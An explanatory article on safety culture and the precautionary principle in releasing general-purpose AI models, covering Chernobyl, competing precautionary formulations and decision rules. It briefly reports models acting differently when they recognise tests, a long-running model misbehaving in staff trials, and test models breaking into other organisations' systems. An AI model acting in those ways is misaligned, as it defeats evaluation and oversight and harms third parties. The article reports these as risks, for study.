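# Safety culture and the precautionary principle in deploying general-purpose AI models

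## What safety culture and the precautionary principle mean, and why general-purpose models strain both

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing software, making images and operating a computer. A developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, usually has to make that decision before anyone can measure all of the model's dangers. Governments that regulate these models face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma": early action can turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed.

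Safety culture, a term that entered common use through nuclear power, is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation acts on danger when doing so requires sacrifice. The precautionary principle, which entered common use through environmental law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.

### Safety culture

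After a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the accident that summer. Its expert advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in their report on the review. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the advisers acknowledged that the term had spread before anyone had settled its meaning, and defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance".

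"Overriding" here means that an operator's safety policy must state clearly that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. The definition covers both organisations and individuals because the advisers thought management must build the framework (clear responsibilities, enough staff, independent review) and employees must respond to it with a questioning attitude, since good procedures fall short if people follow them mechanically.

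The advisers expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", so they described signs that outsiders and managers could use to test that answer. The signs include managers who do not base rewards on output alone, who treat errors mainly as a source of experience, and who avoid punishing people in ways that encourage concealment. Another sign is that a large organisation has an internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. None of these signs depends on nuclear physics, and the IAEA has since broadened its own wording. Its 2016 version, which appears in the radiation-protection glossary ICRPaedia (*Safety culture*, 2019), refers to "protection and safety" instead of nuclear plants.

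### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is usually traced to Germany, where lawmakers developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", while preparing air-pollution legislation in the 1970s. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), written for the European Parliament, gives this account. *The Precautionary Principle*, a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), instead credits Sweden, whose Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let authorities restrict or ban an activity based on a mere risk.

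Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, explains the German version of the principle in *Precautionary principle* (2021). Ordinary danger prevention applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution applies when knowledge of the damage, its likelihood or its cause is incomplete. The state may then act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, provided its measures are proportionate, meaning that they fit the size of the danger and do not create a worse one. Once such indications exist, whoever is causing the risk has to refute them.

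The best-known international statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..." The wording is modest because it covers only serious or irreversible threats, calls only for cost-effective measures, and rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay.

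A stronger version came in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which the organisers published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whatever its severity, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It is directed at corporations as well as governments, and it places the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* contrasts Rio, where governments agreed that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, with Wingspread, where the group held that people must act in spite of uncertainty.

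The choice of wording affects when a developer can release a model. Suppose that tests leave open whether a new model could help a novice build a weapon. Under the Rio wording, the developer cannot use that uncertainty as a reason to skip affordable safeguards, but it may release the model with those safeguards in place. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer has to show that the release is safe, and if it cannot, it has a strong reason to wait. Neither reading is settled as the correct one. According to the OECD, academics have counted at least 19 definitions of the principle, not including later attempts to turn it into a formal decision rule. Bourguignon reports that most experts do not think the principle in itself requires bans or a reversed burden of proof. Its use outside environmental policy is also contested, so anyone who applies it to AI has to defend the analogy.

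### Why the principle needs the culture

A rule to hold back when in doubt works only if the doubt reaches someone with the power to hold back. Chernobyl illustrates this. Operators shut down that type of reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Because of a design flaw, a rod lowered from its highest position first pushed water out of the lower part of its channel, which briefly increased the nuclear reaction there. Engineers discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief engineering organisation told every plant with such reactors that it intended to restrict full withdrawal of the rods. It never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten", as the IAEA's advisers wrote in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In 1986 the Chernobyl operators ran a test with almost all the rods withdrawn. The advisers could not be certain what started the final power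 surge, but they judged that lowering the rods had probably contributed decisively.

In 1986 the advisers had relied on a Soviet account of the accident that stressed the operators' violations and left out the flaw in the rods. By 1992 they placed more weight on the design and found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations. Somebody had recognised the hazard and chosen a precaution, but nobody had both the warning and the responsibility for acting on it. In their 1991 text, the advisers wrote that research organisations must get new findings promptly to "those accountable for safety", with the emphasis the findings deserve.

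In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that this pattern is general. They review disasters including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and conclude that people inside the organisations knew the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisations from acting. A study of disasters cannot show how often organisations received similar warnings and had no accident, whether they ignored the warnings or heeded them. The evidence does show that a cautious policy on paper gives little protection by itself.

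### What is different about general-purpose models

Kroll and colleagues also object to treating AI as so novel that safety science no longer applies. They have a good case when it comes to organisations, since constant rush, poor communication and a dislike of bad news are familiar problems in technology companies and ones that nuclear engineers would recognise. But general-purpose models have features that make it harder to know when to hold back and harder to undo a mistake.

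Developers build general-purpose models with deep learning, in which a training process adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, between many simple processing units until the model reproduces patterns in huge collections of text, images or other data. Because developers do not write a model's abilities into it by hand, they learn much of what it can do by testing it after training, and testing is incomplete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly when testers have limited time or access. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as tests and to behave differently on them. New abilities can appear after testing, when engineers give the model more computing time per question or add software that lets it plan, keep notes and use other programs.

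Pre-release test scores also often overstate how useful a model is in practice, so an alarming score does not prove that the danger is real. Several developers have responded to this uncertainty by releasing models with additional safeguards, because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This approach is close to Principle 15 but falls short of the Wingspread standard, which would have required the developers to rule out that risk.

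A reactor operator knows its plant's purpose and staff, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance, because other companies can build the model into their own software through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another. A customer-service chatbot, a coding tool and a medical assistant may share the same model and the same faults, and a model that is harmless in one setting can do damage in another. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model, built only to direct extra care to high-risk patients, that used past spending as a measure of illness. It underestimated the needs of Black patients in the United States, who spend less on care for equivalent conditions. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed the problem. With a general-purpose model, the people best placed to notice such an error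 often work for another company and have no line of communication to the team that could correct it. The nuclear advisers' demand for clear lines of responsibility is difficult to meet across so many firms.

The speed of development adds to the difficulty. The first stage of training takes weeks or months, but developers can then improve the same base model with further training without repeating that stage, so a successor can follow within months or even weeks. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reported that the complexity of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every seven months.

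The economists Gollier and Treich describe precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. That works well for a chemical, which stays the same while toxicologists study it, but a developer may have replaced a model by the time evidence about it arrives. Supporters of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models early and strengthening safeguards as problems appear, see this as a reason against long waits. They argue that use by real people produces evidence that no laboratory can, and that it is better to collect it while models are weaker. Their argument depends on each release being reversible, or at least limited in the harm it can do.

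### Forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to real use, and how much of it a developer can reverse depends on the form it takes.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can do if a danger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Stop using the model, without outsiders necessarily learning why |
| Staged release | A small outside group first, then wider groups as evidence accumulates | Halt the widening or withdraw access from a limited set of users |
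| General release | The public or any customer, through an app or API | Add filters, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's files | Publish a warning or a corrected version, while existing copies keep working |

A model deployed only inside a company already does real work and can cause harm before its release. Outsiders know less about internal deployment than about any other form. In a staged release, the developer accepts slower growth to keep more options open if something goes wrong. A general release reaches far more people, though the model still runs on computers that the developer controls or has under contract.

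A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a safer version, so a mistaken release is irreversible in the sense used in Principle 15. The advantages of open weights are that outside researchers can study the model directly and small firms can adapt it without the developer's permission.

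Even a closed release is not fully reversible, because withdrawing the model does not remove what other models may have learned from its outputs. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and researchers have used it to pass on advanced abilities with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Incidents and near misses

After release, much of the evidence about a model comes from things going wrong. An incident is an event in which a model caused harm or broke a limit set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant built on a general-purpose model to draft prescriptions, and the assistant writes ten times the correct dose. If the patient takes the medicine and falls ill, that is an incident. If the pharmacist notices the error and calls the clinic, it is a near miss.

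The fault in the model is the same in both cases, and the developer could learn the same thing from each. A sick patient will probably lead to a complaint or an investigation, whereas a corrected prescription leaves little trace unless someone chooses to report it. The IAEA's advisers therefore regarded the reporting of errors with no apparent important consequences as an excellent measure of attitudes at a plant. With a general-purpose model, the report has further to go, from the pharmacist to the clinic, then to the company that sold the assistant, and then to the developer. Meanwhile, other products built on the same model may be making the same mistake.

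## Choosing a decision rule when the danger is uncertain

The person who decides on a release has to judge how much weight to give a warning. Suppose testers report that a new model is unlikely to help an attacker break into hospital networks, but that they cannot rule it out. Neither the Rio nor the Wingspread wording of the precautionary principle specifies how strong the evidence must be or how much a precaution may cost. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have tried to turn the principle into rules precise enough to settle such a case, but critics have argued that this cannot be done.

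### The parts of a precautionary rule

The philosophers Neil Manson and Per Sandin found that most formulations of the precautionary principle share three elements, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. These are a harm that triggers the rule, a standard of evidence that the threat has to meet, and a measure that the decider then has to take. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls them the "tripod" and explains that adjusting each one gives different versions of the principle. His examples include a ban on any activity that could possibly lead to irreversible harm, and a duty to switch to an alternative, where feasible, once there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm.

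Which version of the precautionary principle a developer adopts makes a large difference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out four versions, ranging from weak to strong, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

| Version | Rule | Applied to a model that might help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out controls | The developer may not cite the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing |
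| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | The developer limits the model's abilities to well below the level at which it would help attackers |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection available, unless supporters of the activity show that it poses no appreciable risk | The developer applies the strongest known safeguards or shows that the model does not need them |
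| Prohibition | Ban the activity, unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | The developer holds the model back until it has shown this |

The standard of evidence depends on whether the decision-maker would rather raise a false alarm about a harmless model or miss a real danger. Scientists doing basic research guard mainly against false alarms, because a false finding corrupts later work. Several philosophers cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that regulators should guard mainly against missed dangers, since a mistaken belief that a substance is safe can be disastrous. Toxicologists already do this by taking a dose that proved acceptable in animal experiments and dividing it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for people. They assume that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats until they have better information, even though they don't believe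 it. A developer does the same when it adds safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model would help a novice build a weapon.

On the more careful reading, a reversed burden of proof requires the developer to show safety up to an agreed threshold, and much of the argument is about where that threshold lies. Critics sometimes read it as requiring absolute certainty, which would stop every release. The reversal also gives developers a reason to run tests, whereas a developer that may release until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for it. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed that the two sides share the burden, with objectors offering at least some evidence of serious harm and proponents supplying information about the activity.

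### Three options and an unknown chance

This example uses invented figures to compare the rules. A developer has finished a model that may contain a hidden danger. Full release yields 100 units, minus 5,000 if the danger is real. Staged release yields 80, minus 500 if the danger is real, because a smaller group of users limits both the benefit and the damage. Holding the model back yields 50 either way. The units measure everything that matters to anyone affected, including people who never use the model, rather than the developer's profit.

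| Option | Outcome if there is no danger | Outcome if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −4,900 |
| Staged release | 80 | −420 |
| Holding | 50 | 50 |

If the developer knows the chance of danger, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, full release is worth 100 − 5,000*p*, staged release 80 − 500*p*, and holding 50. Full release is best when *p* is below 0.44%, because the 20 units it gains over staged release outweigh the expected loss from the extra 4,500 units it puts at risk. Staged release is best from 0.44% to 6%, and holding is best above 6%. This ordinary rule can already be quite cautious. At a 1% chance of danger, full release is worth no more than holding, even though it would turn out well 99 times in 100.

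Calculating expected value requires a probability, and testers of general-purpose models seldom have a reliable one. If they can say only that the chance lies between 0.1% and 10%, each of the three options is best somewhere in that range. The developer could treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of about 5% and makes staged release the best choice, at 55 units against 50 for holding. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns against this kind of reasoning. He calls it the "tuxedo fallacy" when people decide as though they had reliable probabilities but don't, which gives them an illusion of control. Nothing in the test results supports the assumption of equal likelihood that produces the 5% average.

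### Preparing for the worst case

Under the maximin rule, a decider picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which in the example means holding. The rule needs no probabilities, but it gives poor answers if people apply it everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 units with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of eight units to avoid a possible loss of one.

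The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls's work on justice:

- The decider cannot know the probabilities, or has only extremely insecure estimates of them.
- The decider cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
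- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, and Gardiner thinks that people who disagree about climate policy mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold. An AI release often meets the first condition and, where the feared harm is a weapon or a large cyberattack, the third. The second is doubtful, because neither a developer that has spent heavily on a model nor a patient whom the model might help regards the gain from releasing it as trivial. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision easy. When a precaution reliably prevents a catastrophe and almost nothing is lost by taking it, many rival rules lead to the same choice, so the restricted rule offers little help once caution requires giving up a lot.

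Maximin gives the same answer whether the chance of danger is one in ten or one in a million, so it ignores what testers know when they can give a range for that chance. A modified rule, gamma-maximin, uses the range. The decider works out each option's expected value at every probability in the range and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. An option's regret is the difference in value between the two, and the decider picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

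| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 95 | −400 | 450 |
| Staged release | 79.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Holding | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Holding the model back has the best worst-case expected value, 50, so a developer following gamma-maximin chooses it. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, 20, so a developer following minimax regret chooses that instead. If the danger turns out to be unlikely, the developer that held the model back gave up 45 units. If the danger turns out to have a 10% probability, the developer that staged its release is 20 units worse off than if it had held the model back.

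The two developers have the same test results and value every outcome the same way, but they reach different decisions because they use different rules. A developer that publishes its evidence but not its rule therefore leaves out part of the basis for its decision. It could also pick a rule after seeing the results to justify the decision management wants, which is a good reason to settle the rule beforehand.

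The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that the decider forgoes. Hansson defends maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. He adds that minimax regret requires the decider to put numbers on outcomes, while maximin requires only a ranking. For model releases, the choice depends largely on whether the developer could recover from the bad outcome of a staged release. Minimax regret has the better case if the developer could close the accounts and repair the damage, but Hansson's argument for maximin is stronger if the damage would be permanent or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

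Further testing can settle a disagreement between the rules by narrowing the range, even when argument about the rules cannot settle it. With the lower end of the range at 0.1%, the rules disagree about whether to hold if the upper end is between 6% and 15%, but not outside those limits. They also disagree when the upper end is between about 0.44% and 0.79%, where gamma-maximin favours staged release and minimax regret favours full release. If further tests brought the upper end down from 10% to 5%, the developer following gamma-maximin would also choose staged release, because the lowest expected value of staged release would rise to 55.

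### The objection that caution forbids everything

Hansson illustrates the conflict between the rules with a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would do some harm to land animals that drink the water, and it might not work. Minimax regret favours adding it, while maximin favours leaving the lake alone. A cautious person could defend either choice, since the lake may die without the chemical and the chemical would itself do damage.

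Sunstein builds a general objection on this feature of precautions. He considers the strong form of the principle, which calls for regulation whenever there is a minimally plausible danger to people or nature, however thin the evidence and however great the expense. He argues that this form "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, carries such a risk. Long testing of new drugs protects patients from unsafe ones but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the United States government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from five to more than a hundred, at a yearly cost of over $200 million. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close local water companies and drive people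 to private wells with even more arsenic.

The same difficulty arises with the model that might help someone attack a hospital. If it can find weaknesses in hospital software, it can probably help the hospital's staff find and repair them, and withholding it leaves those weaknesses in place for an attacker with another tool. A developer that refuses every option with a possible risk of serious harm can neither release the model nor withhold it. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's objection to AI and finds that the principle gives little guidance. In its view, the possible harm is clearly serious enough to trigger the principle, but it is unclear whether the evidence is strong enough, and nobody can yet judge whether AI's harms would be worse than the loss of its benefits.

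Sunstein thinks people overlook the paralysis that the precautionary principle causes because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, they fear hazards that come easily to mind, and they tend to trust what is natural. These habits may well explain the principle's wide appeal, but they don't prove that a particular precaution is mistaken. They also don't all push towards caution when the decision is whether to deploy an AI model. Because of loss aversion, a company with a finished model may feel the loss of a launch more keenly than a harm that nobody has yet seen.

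Sunstein calls the weak form of the precautionary principle sensible, and useful against people who demand proof before they will act. He suggests applying it by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A developer could adopt this approach without settling any of the philosophical disputes.

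### Whether proportionality answers it

Defenders of the principle often reply that a precaution need not be a ban, because it has to be in proportion to the danger. Steel thinks proportionality is the right place to look for an answer but finds this reply too vague, because Sunstein's objection applies to any precaution, however mild, whose own risks are serious enough to trigger the principle. Steel finds the same problem with the suggestion that the principle should ignore very improbable dangers, since a precaution's side effects may be probable enough to count.

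He therefore replaces proportionality with two tests. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, the decider should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. To find a usable version of the principle, the decider first sets a safety target, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

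A rule against any choice that might lead to serious attacks fails the consistency test for the hospital model, because both releasing the model and holding it back might lead to them. The developer then has to raise the standard of evidence, for example to a demonstration in realistic tests. Suppose testers have shown that the model gives attackers substantial new help, and nobody has comparable evidence that a two-month delay would cause attacks. Holding the model back now passes the consistency test. But if releasing it only to hospital security staff would prevent the misuse just as well, that is the better choice under the efficiency test, because it is less burdensome.

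This answers the charge that the principle forbids everything. It also helps in practice, because a developer that claims delay would lead to deaths has to support that claim with evidence as strong as it demands from its critics. Two problems remain. Where the evidence for harm from release and from delay is equally strong, there may be no version of the principle that passes, and the developer has to decide on other grounds. The developer also has to choose the safety target, because the tests do not set one. In the three-option example, a developer whose target is to avoid any loss above 500 units can choose staged release or holding, and efficiency then favours staged release. If the target is to avoid any loss at all, only holding passes.

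Steel also uses historical cases to dispute the idea that the risks of acting and of not acting usually balance. He examined cases that critics had cited as excessive caution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that in many of them governments had imposed no regulation, and that in most of the others the measures were limited and easy to reverse. One supposed excess was a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Cases where governments ignored early warnings, such as asbestos, did far more damage. Steel concludes that delaying precautions is a systematic error wherever an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or distant. Those conditions fit a company about to release a model fairly well, but most of the evidence comes from environmental and health regulation, and withdrawing a regulated chemical differs from delaying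 software that others may soon match.

### The argument that the principle is incoherent

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) argued more generally that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He supported this with two mathematical proofs, each of which derives a contradiction from a version of the principle and conditions that a reasonable decision rule should meet.

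One proof, by Peterson, concerns a rule under which the decider always prefers the option less likely to end in catastrophe and is indifferent when the chances are equal. Suppose two release plans each have a 1% chance of disaster. Plan A has a 0.9% chance of killing a thousand people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million, and plan B reverses those chances. A decider who follows the rule must be indifferent between them. But Peterson also reasonably requires the decider to prefer the plan that makes the worse outcome less likely, all else being equal, and by that standard plan A is clearly better. This contradiction affects only rules that put all catastrophes in one class.

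The other proof is harder to reject because it uses a much weaker version of the principle. Under this version, if two options could each lead to an equally bad catastrophe, neither chance is negligible, and one is sufficiently larger than the other, the decision-maker must avoid the riskier option. Peterson argues that nobody can consistently hold both this rule and the idea that people should sometimes accept a little more risk of catastrophe in return for better ordinary outcomes. A developer that follows the rule has to turn down the riskier release however many people it would benefit.

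Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replied that the proof assumes people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary gains on a common scale, which supporters of the principle deny. He also thought that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty was too narrow for the cases that matter most. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since shown that the contradictions arise even without those assumptions. His version of the second proof requires only one pair of options in which the one sufficiently more likely to bring catastrophe is still acceptable. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also found it difficult to make the principle consistent with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and more ordinary goods.

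Given these results, a developer can still be cautious but has to choose whether to give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority or allow some trade-offs. In practice, a company that releases capable models has already accepted some. It therefore cannot defend a particular refusal by saying that avoiding catastrophe always comes first, and has to explain why the risk was too large for the benefit in that case. In later work, Peterson still defended a version of the precautionary principle, but one that applies to beliefs instead of actions. Under this version, decision-makers should prefer beliefs that are likely to protect human health, even if those beliefs are somewhat less accurate.

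Stewart suggests applying both kinds of reasoning in turn. The decider first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range, then applies gamma-maximin to those. With the range of 0.1% to 10%, all three options survive the first step and the second leads to holding. If the range were 0.1% to 5%, the first step would eliminate holding, which is best only above 6%. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer the opposite order, which lets precaution overrule expected value instead of only choosing among the options that expected value leaves open. If only full release risks a loss that counts as catastrophic, that order leaves staged release and holding, and the choice between them again depends on whether the chance of danger is above or below 6%.

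### Red, amber and green zones

Economist Kim Kaivanto's Lancaster University working paper *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) examines when trade-offs justify acting before the evidence is in. It describes opponents of precaution who appeal to an "innovation principle". In its strongest form, this principle is that speculative worries should never hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto regards this as the mirror image of the strongest precautionary principle, since each treats one kind of loss as impossible to outweigh. The weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because each requires a regulator to weigh the losses from both possible mistakes.

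One mistake is to stop a harmless innovation, and the other is to let a harmful one spread. For each mistake, the regulator estimates how much worse it is than the right decision would have been, and multiplies that cost by the chance that the innovation is harmless or harmful, as the case may be. The ratio that matters is

(chance of no harm × extra cost of stopping a harmless innovation) ÷ (chance of harm × extra cost of allowing a harmful one).

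Kaivanto combines this ratio with signal detection theory, a method for setting the cutoff at which a test result should count as an alarm. A small ratio means that missing a danger is by far the worse mistake, so the best cutoff is low. In the red zone, the ratio is so small that practically any result would count as an alarm, so waiting for the result is pointless and the regulator should intervene at once. When the ratio is very large, practically no result would count as an alarm, and the regulator should give the green light. In the amber zone between the two, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

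The boundaries depend on how well tests tell harmful innovations from harmless ones, a standard measure of which is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. With a gap of 1, Kaivanto's formulas and the tolerance used in the paper's illustrations give an amber zone of ratios from about 0.04 to 23. With a gap of 0.2, where tests do only slightly better than guessing, the zone shrinks to about 0.57 to 1.75. With no gap, the zone disappears, and the regulator intervenes when the ratio is below 1 and allows the innovation when it is above 1.

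In the three-option example, a developer choosing between holding and full release loses 50 units by holding a harmless model and 4,950 by releasing a dangerous one. The ratio of the expected loss from holding to the expected loss from releasing is about 10 if the chance of danger is 0.1%, exactly 1 if it is 1%, and about 0.09 if it is 10%. With the better test, the testers' whole range falls in the amber zone, and the developer should run the test before deciding. With the poor test, the low end of the range is green and the high end is red, so people with different hunches about the danger will confidently call for opposite policies. Kaivanto expects the same polarisation when the public stops trusting risk science, because tests are of no use to someone who does not believe them.

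The answer also depends on which precaution the developer is considering. If the developer compares full release with staged release rather than with holding the model back, the ratio reaches 1 at a 0.44% chance of danger. Kaivanto therefore insists that nobody can decide whether precaution is justified without specifying the precaution. The calculation must also include the precaution's side effects. When governments phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals and also warmed the climate.

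The calculation should include the value of keeping options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when decision-makers expect to learn more and one choice is irreversible, they should give extra credit to the reversible choices. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Withholding the model and releasing it in stages both deserve this credit, and a staged release can also produce some of the evidence decision-makers need, as supporters of iterative deployment point out.

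Some regulators already run trials of this kind in "regulatory sandboxes", where a firm tests a product with real users for a limited time and on a small scale. A mistaken approval does less damage in a small trial, so a case can move from red to amber while the regulator learns more. Kaivanto thinks this can work for a particular application of a general-purpose model but not for the model itself. The model has too many uses for a small trial to represent. Staged release has the same limit, because the first group of users may never attempt what a later group will.

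The decision model's main weakness is that it requires a probability of harm and a finite estimate of how bad each mistake would be. The developer of a new AI model often lacks these numbers, so a definite red or green result can rest on guesses. The decision model is more useful for finding out which guesses affect the result. If every plausible figure puts a release in the red zone, people can stop disputing the exact figures.

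### Whether the law has already chosen

Under most of these rules, a developer or government can choose whether to be cautious at all. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments no longer have that choice. Experts disagree about the probability that AI could cause human extinction, but the three hold that most experts accept it is above zero. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to any threat to humanity's existence. Human rights law also requires states to protect life. They conclude that the principle and this duty together oblige states to regulate AI development now, without waiting for certainty.

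Each step is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content remains contested. Two decades earlier, Sunstein cited legal scholars who found opinion divided on whether it had become binding custom, and an American official who compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. The principle has since appeared in many more treaties and declarations, but its use in environmental agreements does not show that governments accepted it for computing. It is also a long step from protecting life against known threats to protecting it against a threat whose probability nobody can estimate.

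If courts accepted the argument, the obligation would fall on states. It would affect developers only through national law or instruments addressed to them, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The principle Druzin and colleagues rely on is also close to the Rio wording, under which uncertainty does not justify postponing measures. A government could satisfy it by requiring staged release, making developers prove that models above some level of ability are safe, or ordering them to withhold a model whenever the upper estimate of danger exceeds a fixed figure. In the three-option example, those policies would lead to different decisions about the same model.

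## Deciding which incidents are acceptable

A developer that releases a model in stages accepts that some early users will run into faults its tests missed. It could wait for proof of safety, but that proof may depend on evidence that only users can supply. Much of the dispute over releases is therefore about which failures a developer may allow in order to learn from them.

### The case for learning from use

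OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, or releasing models as they are developed, depends on a forecast that AI will improve gradually. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ability. On that view, today's systems matter mainly as practice for the jump, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI therefore initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Iterative deployment also gives society time to adapt.

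OpenAI began giving outside programmers access to its models in 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. The company let some of its staff use a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods, and they observed failures that its tests had not covered. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. When it replayed sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. This is OpenAI's own account of its success. The trial also involved a limited group under monitoring, so it is better evidence for staged release than for releasing a model to everyone.

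OpenAI is a well-known advocate of learning from use, but it does not want to learn about every danger that way. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and it expects that some models may be too risky to release widely. It might open those models only to trusted users, or release tools that the models helped to make. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for dangers that the company should prepare for in advance, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

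The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in general terms in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers and recover from them. He argued that a society that allows no trial without a guarantee against error can try nothing, because nobody knows in advance how a new thing will turn out. In his view, such a society also loses the safety that new things would have brought, and the wealth and knowledge that help people recover when something goes wrong. He still supported anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. For a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list, his advice would usually be resilience.

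The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work and reluctant to trust new tools with important tasks. That leaves time to correct mistakes. They want governments to prepare society to absorb harm, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and collecting incident reports. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because a few heavily guarded models are single points of failure. They also expect a system to prove itself on less important work before anyone gives it consequential decisions. That expectation looks weaker after 2026, when models under test at several companies got into other organisations' computer systems even though nobody had entrusted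 those models with anything important.

Holden Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that American regulators of nuclear power can put numbers on risk because they look at a limited set of events that would damage a reactor core. The dangers of AI are much broader and vaguer, and understanding them as well could take decades. Some people conclude that AI development should wait for that understanding, and others that regulation should. Karnofsky suggests that companies publish rough policies early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. These policies would be "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises stronger safeguards if its tests show that a model has a given dangerous ability. Critics should then focus less on the policies' lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises them and whether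 it lists and eventually answers the open questions.

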